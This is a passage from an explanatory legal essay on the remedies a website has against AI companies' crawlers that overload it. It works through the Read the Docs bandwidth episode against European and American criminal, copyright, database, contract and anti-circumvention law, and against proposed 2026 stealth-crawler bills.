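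The bill's explanatory notes, published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, cite denial-of-service attacks as an example of how an ordinary act such as sending data can cause serious disruption. The disruption must be significant, and the data processing must be of substantial importance. The second requirement screens out trivial cases, as the BGH (2021), Germany's highest criminal court, confirmed in a ransomware case. According to the notes, data processing for scientific work is normally important enough, so a research library's catalogue should qualify.

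Intention is harder to prove against a crawler's operator. According to the notes, the offender must be aware that the act will necessarily disadvantage someone else, though any impairment counts as a disadvantage. An operator that knows its crawler is making searches fail and leaves it running may meet this test without any hostility to the library. Knowing only that there is a risk is probably not enough.

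Austria's offence is closer to the British one. The text in JUSLINE's *§ 126b StGB Störung der Funktionsfähigkeit eines Computersystems* does not mention an intention to harm anyone. *DDoS Attacken* (2010), an article about an earlier version of the offence, says the offender need only have seriously considered a severe disruption possible and accepted it.

| Law | Effect on the system | State of mind about the disruption |
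|---|---|---|
| Britain, section 3 | None required | Intent or recklessness |
| EU minimum, Article 4 | Serious hindrance or interruption | Intent |
| Germany, section 303b | Significant disruption of important data processing | Intent to harm, or awareness that harm must follow |
| Austria, section 126b | Severe disruption | Seriously considering it possible and accepting it |

An operator that knows a catalogue might fail and doesn't care could therefore be guilty in Britain or Austria but probably not in Germany.

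Hoffmanns thinks the present section 303b would cover the Lufthansa protest, because the organiser wanted to damage customers' trust in online booking. He would not punish protesters who reload a page by hand, since they use the site as its owner intended and the owner decides how much capacity to provide. But he holds people responsible for an outage if they used software to send requests faster than any person could. Crawlers do this, so on his reasoning a crawler's operator could not simply blame the library for having too few servers. A prosecutor would still have to prove the intention to harm, which was obvious in the Lufthansa case.

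### Mining rights and Ryanair's tick box

Criminal law deals with the harm to the server, but an AI company may have a right under EU law to copy the pages. The 2019 Copyright Directive permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and Article 4 covers everyone else, including AI companies. Both require lawful access to the material.

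Copyright owners can opt out of mining under Article 4, but not under Article 3. For material online, they can do so by machine-readable means, and robots.txt is an obvious candidate. A company that copies protected work after a valid opt-out cannot rely on Article 4, so the file may have more effect on a copyright claim in the EU than it did in *Ziff Davis*.

Neither article gives a company permission to overload a server. Article 3(3) allows owners to protect the security and integrity of the networks and databases that hold their works, as long as the measures go no further than necessary. According to one of the directive's recitals, owners may face a large number of requests and downloads. A rate limit would suit this purpose well, but a library that permanently blocked every researcher after one bad week would probably exceed what is necessary. Article 4 has no matching paragraph, but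 owners need one less because they can opt out of commercial mining altogether.

The owner of a catalogue that consists mostly of facts may have no copyright to reserve, but can still set conditions by contract. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a price-comparison site had collected Ryanair's flight data automatically and earned commission on bookings. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that banned commercial scraping without a licence. An appeal court in Amsterdam rejected Ryanair's claims, and the Dutch Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's Database Directive limited what Ryanair could put in its terms.

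That directive protects a database by copyright if the selection or arrangement of its contents is original. It also gives a separate database right to a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. In return, lawful users of a protected database have some rights that no contract can take away. The Court of Justice held that these user rights do not apply to an unprotected database, so its owner may restrict its use by contract as far as national law allows. PR Aviation objected that owners would then have more freedom to restrict the use of an unprotected database than a protected one. The court answered that protection is still valuable because it applies automatically, without any contract.

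Judge Alsup reached almost the opposite conclusion about X's terms in its case against Bright Data. A European owner has more freedom to restrict the copying of facts, but must show that the other side agreed. The law firm Elvinger Hoss notes that such terms may bind only people who knew of and accepted them. If PR Aviation had taken the same data from another comparison site, Ryanair's terms would not have applied. The Court of Justice only interpreted the directive and left the Dutch courts to decide whether PR Aviation had broken a binding contract.

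A tick box would take a library's readers one click and help the library prove that a crawler's operator had accepted a search limit. The limit should apply to the rate of searches, since the 2019 directive also makes contract terms unenforceable if they stop research organisations from mining under Article 3.

A library that has spent heavily on compiling its catalogue may also have the database right, which lets it forbid the taking of a substantial part of the contents. The library can also forbid repeated and systematic taking of small parts if this conflicts with the normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms the maker's interests. A crawler running hundreds of thousands of searches a day could well infringe the right, and the library could cite the outage as evidence of the conflict. But the right protects only the contents, so a crawler that repeatedly sent the same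 search and got no results could take the catalogue offline without infringing it.

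## The remedies applied to a recorded overload

Few sites have published exactly what a crawler cost them. One exception is Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software on a small budget. Its *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) gives the volume of traffic, the bill and the crawler operator's response for one episode that May. The operator paid, so no court ruled on the episode, and cases with different facts are the only basis for predicting how the claims would have fared.

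### 73 terabytes of manuals

The crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped web pages in May 2024, almost 10 of them in a single day. The bandwidth cost over $5,000, or about seven cents a gigabyte. Because of a bug, the crawler downloaded the same files hundreds of times each. Web servers usually send the date a file last changed so that programs can skip files they already have, but this crawler did not check it. One of the files was 5.9 megabytes and had not changed since 2021. If that size was typical, the crawler made about 12.4 million downloads that month, or 4.6 a second. UNC's catalogue received more requests per second on 4 December 2024, though a page of search results is much smaller than a zipped manual.

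Read the Docs' own setup contributed to the bill. The site pays nothing for bandwidth when its cache serves a request, but the crawler used an old URL that redirected to one outside the cache.

Read the Docs blocked the crawler and emailed the company that ran it, which Read the Docs did not name. The company was "very responsive" and covered the bandwidth cost. In a second case that June, someone used Facebook's content downloader to take 10 terabytes, which would have cost about $700 at the same rate. An email to the contact address in the bot's user agent string bounced. Facebook never replied to the messages, and its bots were still scraping the site aggressively when Read the Docs wrote about the cases.

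### How the claims would have fared

A trespass claim in California would probably have failed because Read the Docs reported extra load on its servers but no outage or slowdown. Its best argument would have been that the crawler raised its hosting bill, since the *Hamidi* majority relied partly on the fact that Intel's computers had not become more expensive to run. But Judge Alsup accepted X's spending as a measure of impairment because X said its original servers had run out of capacity. That reasoning may not extend to cloud hosting, which can supply more bandwidth for a fee without turning readers away. The crawler's operator could also have argued that the servers belonged to Amazon's cloud business, and that Read the Docs, which calls itself "generally bot friendly", had permitted the downloads until it blocked them.

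Under the CFAA, the $5,000 loss would have been easier to prove than the damage. The crawler's operator might have disputed whether a bandwidth bill counts as loss when nothing interrupted the service, so staff time spent on the response would have mattered. At $50 an hour, 100 hours would reach the threshold without the bill. But section 1030(a)(5) also requires damage, and the files stayed intact and available. A bug is poor evidence of intent, too. The offence of obtaining information does not require damage, but reading public pages is probably not unauthorised access in the Ninth Circuit.

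Contract damages would have been simple to calculate from the invoice, but proving a contract would have been harder, since Read the Docs did not mention any terms that the operator had accepted. Under a fixed charge per request, such as Ticketmaster's $0.25 for each request above 1,000 a day, 12.4 million downloads would cost about $3.1 million. That is some 600 times the bandwidth bill, and a court might well call it a penalty. A term that charged the cost of bandwidth used above a daily allowance would be much easier to defend.

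Section 1201 would have given Read the Docs very little help. Read the Docs limited how many requests one address could make, which failed because the traffic came from many addresses, but a limit on speed is hard to describe as a control on access. The copyright in the manuals would also normally belong to the projects that wrote them, so Read the Docs would have needed their authority. An ordinary copyright claim would not have fitted the harm either, because server load is not one of the four fair use factors. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists these as the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

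### Changing one fact at a time

Each column of this table changes one fact and leaves the rest as they were in May 2024.

| Claim | An outage occurs | The operator ignores a warning | The crawler passes a login without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Much stronger | Permission is withdrawn, but impairment is still missing | Permission is missing, but so is impairment |
| CFAA, causing damage | Damage is shown, but not intent or unauthorised access | Little change without damage | Access is unauthorised, but damage is missing |
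| CFAA, obtaining information | No change | Little change for public pages in the Ninth Circuit | Much stronger |
| Contract | Higher damages, if there is a contract | Much stronger if the warning quotes terms that apply | Stronger if the operator accepted terms to get an account |
| Section 1201 | No change | No change | Possible, if the login protects copyrighted work with the owners' authority |

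Whether a crawler causes an outage depends partly on the site. Ten terabytes in a day averages about 926 megabits a second. An archive with a one-gigabit connection would have had about 7% of its capacity left for other users, and probably none at busy moments. The archive could sue for trespass even though a bug had caused the overload, because it would only have to prove that the crawler's operator meant to send the requests. The operator's best defence would be that the archive, being public, had implicitly permitted the requests.

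An owner has a much stronger case with both a warning and an outage than with a warning alone, because the two together could support claims under California's section 502(c)(5) and perhaps the CFAA's transmission clause. If the first operator had ignored the email and kept crawling for another month, it could no longer have said that it didn't know about the bug, but Read the Docs' servers would still have been working.

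The $5,000 bill would matter most if the crawler had got past a login, for example by using a revoked password. Read the Docs could then show that the crawler had gained unauthorised access and obtained information, and would not need to show damage. *Moxie* does not require technological harm, but a court that does might still refuse to count a bandwidth bill.

### What a site needs to record

For each request, a site's logs should show the time, the network address, the user agent string, the page, the size of the reply, whether the request succeeded, whether the cache answered it and how long it took. Read the Docs published details of this kind for one file, and they show mistakes by both the crawler and Read the Docs. To prove impairment, the site also needs to know how much spare capacity each server had, and each server's hourly record of readers' response times and failed requests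 before and during the crawl.

Blocking a crawler produces evidence if the site measures its traffic before and after. When Read the Docs blocked every bot that Cloudflare identified as an AI crawler, bandwidth for downloaded files fell by 75%, from about 800 gigabytes a day to 200. The drop is good evidence of the load from AI crawlers as a group, but it does not show any one operator's share. A site that might sue would learn more by blocking suspected crawlers one at a time, if its servers can handle the others in the meantime.

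The site should keep every notice it sends, with proof of when it arrived. A bounced email like the one to Facebook shows that the site tried to warn the operator, but not that the operator knew about the problem, so a second notice should go to the company's legal department. The notice should include log entries, a description of the harm, and a request rate the site would accept.

The site should record the costs of extra capacity, staff time and new filters separately, because they count differently under each claim. Donated hosting is harder to count. Amazon gives Read the Docs a limited number of credits each year, and the site expected the crawlers to use them up early. A site that runs out of credits has to pay cash, though the crawler's operator might argue that using donated credits costs nothing. The site should also record when it fixed its own faults, since courts expect a victim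 to take reasonable steps to limit a loss. After discovering the redirect, Read the Docs could not have left it in place for a year and charged the operator for the whole period.

### Finding out who sent the traffic

Read the Docs could send the first operator a bill because the crawler identified itself. The second crawler also had an identifiable user agent, but Read the Docs could not tell whether Meta was crawling or someone else was using Facebook's tool.

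If a crawler's operator conceals their identity, an American site owner can sue an unnamed defendant, traditionally called John Doe, and ask the court to subpoena the company that supplied the IP address. Once the company names its customer, the owner can amend the complaint to name that customer. On 6 July 2023 X Corp. (2023) sued four John Does in Dallas County, Texas, identifying each only by an IP address. It alleged that they had flooded Twitter's sign-up page with automated requests and "severely taxed" its servers, and it sought more than $1 million. The law firm ZwillGen saw the suit as part of a possible trend of social media platforms suing scrapers that profit from their data.

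The petition contained no figures for requests, failures or response times. X Corp. argued that the volume of requests showed that the defendants were scraping. That does not quite follow, because a sign-up page has no posts to copy, though the defendants may have wanted accounts to scrape with. X Corp. sued only for unjust enrichment, although its allegations about the servers would have suited a trespass claim better. No outcome seems to have been reported.

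X had a reasonable chance of learning some names. It believed the defendants had contracts with companies that ran data centres in Dallas County. A company that rents out servers normally knows who pays for them, although the customer may have given a false name or be reselling the service.

Residential proxies, which UNC's engineers suspected were behind their library's traffic, remove this advantage. San Saba News' *Stop the Bad Bots*, an opinion piece for the news publishers' campaign, says that foreign operators hijack home devices for this purpose. One subpoena can cover many addresses at the same internet provider, but the provider can name only households, most of which have probably never heard of the library. The server's owner would then have to find the proxy company, perhaps by examining a householder's device, and get its customer records. If the company is abroad or keeps few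 records, the search may end there.

### An order or a payment

An injunction would have been little use against the first operator, which answered its email and paid. It would have been more useful against the second, which continued scraping. But a judge might decide that money was an adequate remedy, because the bandwidth charge could be calculated at seven cents a gigabyte. Evidence that readers could not reach the manuals would better support an injunction, since that harm is hard to measure in money. An injunction also binds only the defendant and those acting with it, so winning against one crawler's operator may not stop the others. A court may require the site to post a bond, as one did with eBay.

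Damages can cover past harm, but the sums are often too small to justify a lawsuit. At $400 an hour, $5,000 would pay for twelve and a half hours of a lawyer's time, which is unlikely to cover a complaint and the response to one motion to dismiss. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, though the CDAFA and section 1201 allow a court to award fees to the winner. Read the Docs estimated that its download traffic would cost about $1,500 a month if all of it reached its main servers. Legal fees in the early stages of a federal case could use up even a full year of that, $18,000.

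A claim for $5,000 is small enough for the small-claims courts of some states, where people usually appear without lawyers. Such a court might suit a claim against a crawler operator that admits the downloads and disputes only the bill. But it is poorly suited to obtaining a company's crawler logs, and it may have no power over a defendant from another state. For most sites, the best first step is therefore to email the operator the log entries and the invoice. This worked for Read the Docs in May 2024, though that operator had given its real name and apparently cared about its reputation.

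### Blocks, puzzles and paid access

Most sites that have described such traffic use technical defenses. Read the Docs temporarily blocked AI crawlers and planned stricter rate limits and better caching. In an account that appears with OSnews' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies*, an administrator of a public archive described limiting requests to the pages that needed the most computing power and blocking large ranges of IP addresses. The archive was short of computing power, not bandwidth, but the administrator thought buying more servers would be pointless if the crawlers then sent more traffic.

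The archive was also considering Anubis, a program that gives each new visitor's browser a small calculation, called a proof-of-work test, to do before it can load the page. The browser combines the server's text with one number after another and scrambles each combination with a standard formula until the output begins with enough zeros. Finding an output that begins with four zeros in base 16 takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average, which a laptop can usually make in about a second or less. The server needs only one calculation to check the answer.

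The puzzle takes very little computing for a reader, and not much for a determined crawler either. Solving a separate puzzle for each of the 648,861 requests that UNC received on 4 December would take about 42.5 billion attempts. One processor core making a million attempts a second would finish in about 12 hours. The test works mainly against crawlers that cannot run its code, but it also shuts out harmless bots and readers whose browsers do not run the code.

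EFF describes its suggested defences as "technically advanced and incomplete", a serious drawback for a small archive with no engineers. Since many bots collect the same material for the same purpose, EFF suggests that specialised suppliers could provide the data, so that AI companies would not each have to scrape every site. Websites could also give crawlers a separate access point. Read the Docs offered something similar, an integration that would tell AI companies which manuals had changed so that they could download only those. By July 2024 no company had contacted Read the Docs except in reply to a complaint.

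Sites can also charge crawlers for access. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) announced that the company would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid for content. A price gives an operator a reason not to download the same file hundreds of times. But Cloudflare can charge only the crawlers it recognises, and charging gives operators willing to disguise their bots more reason to do so.

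Some proposals would extend robots.txt, which can now only allow or refuse a visit, to let a site set conditions on how others use its content. Grimmelmann describes several in *AI Scraping and the Open Web*, an essay for the computing society ACM, including Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy. Publishers tried a similar system, the Automated Content Access Protocol, in 2006. It never caught on, but Grimmelmann thinks the new proposals have more support in the industry. They could help a site that objects to AI training, but a site short of capacity needs a limit on speed or volume. A crawler's operator can ignore either kind of instruction.

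### Two bills about hidden crawlers

American legislators considered two bills on crawlers in 2026, both aimed mainly at concealment. The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) would require a crawler that visits a news site to identify itself and disclose every purpose its operator could use the content for. An operator would violate the act by using an undisclosed crawler in a way that would "damage, impair or burden" the site or cause it economic harm. The state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) reported in *Web Scraping Digest* that the legislature passed the bill on 5 June and that it was still awaiting the governor's signature in mid-October.

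The federal *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would protect every kind of website. It would prohibit using an undisclosed bot in a way "reasonably likely" to burden a site's technical or commercial operation. It would separately prohibit disguising a bot as a human for use with generative AI. Brown (2026) points out in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that this second ban does not depend on any burden. Penalties could reach $53,000 per violation. Three members introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, and Senators Wicker and Luján introduced a Senate version that autumn.

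Under the federal bill, the May 2024 crawler might have been unlawful even though it used its real name, because its operator would also have had to disclose how it proposed to use the manuals. An extra $5,000 in bandwidth could well count as a commercial burden, which is easier to prove than impairment under *Hamidi*. But Read the Docs could not have sued under the bill. The Federal Trade Commission and the states would enforce it, and the states could seek compensation for their residents. The New York bill would not have applied, since Read the Docs is not a news site, and it would not help a university library either.

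A crawler that disclosed everything and still took a site offline would not violate either bill. Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, make this objection to the federal version, for which more than 300 media representatives had lobbied that September. They also worry about journalists, who use scrapers for work such as the *Wall Street Journal*'s analysis of over 31,000 officials' financial disclosures. Brown adds that a researcher testing whether a shop charges people different prices may get a false answer if every request discloses the study. Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, accept that aggressive crawling is a growing problem but think the bill fails to address it.

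The New York bill would do more to help identify violators. It would let a news publisher get a subpoena before suing, ordering a service provider to identify an alleged violator and preserve evidence. Martinez and colleagues note that the bill does not seem to restrict what the publisher does with the name, so the publisher could send a warning or bring other claims. They think the bill may affect proxy companies as well as internet providers. EFF and other civil-society groups objected that publishers would not have to show any misconduct or injury. The bill's text supports this objection, since it tells the court clerk to sign the subpoena without requiring either. A better version would let any site get a subpoena, but only if the site swore that its service had failed and attached the logs. That would protect most researchers and journalists from being identified, and would give a library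 in UNC's position a cheaper way to start looking for the crawler's operator.
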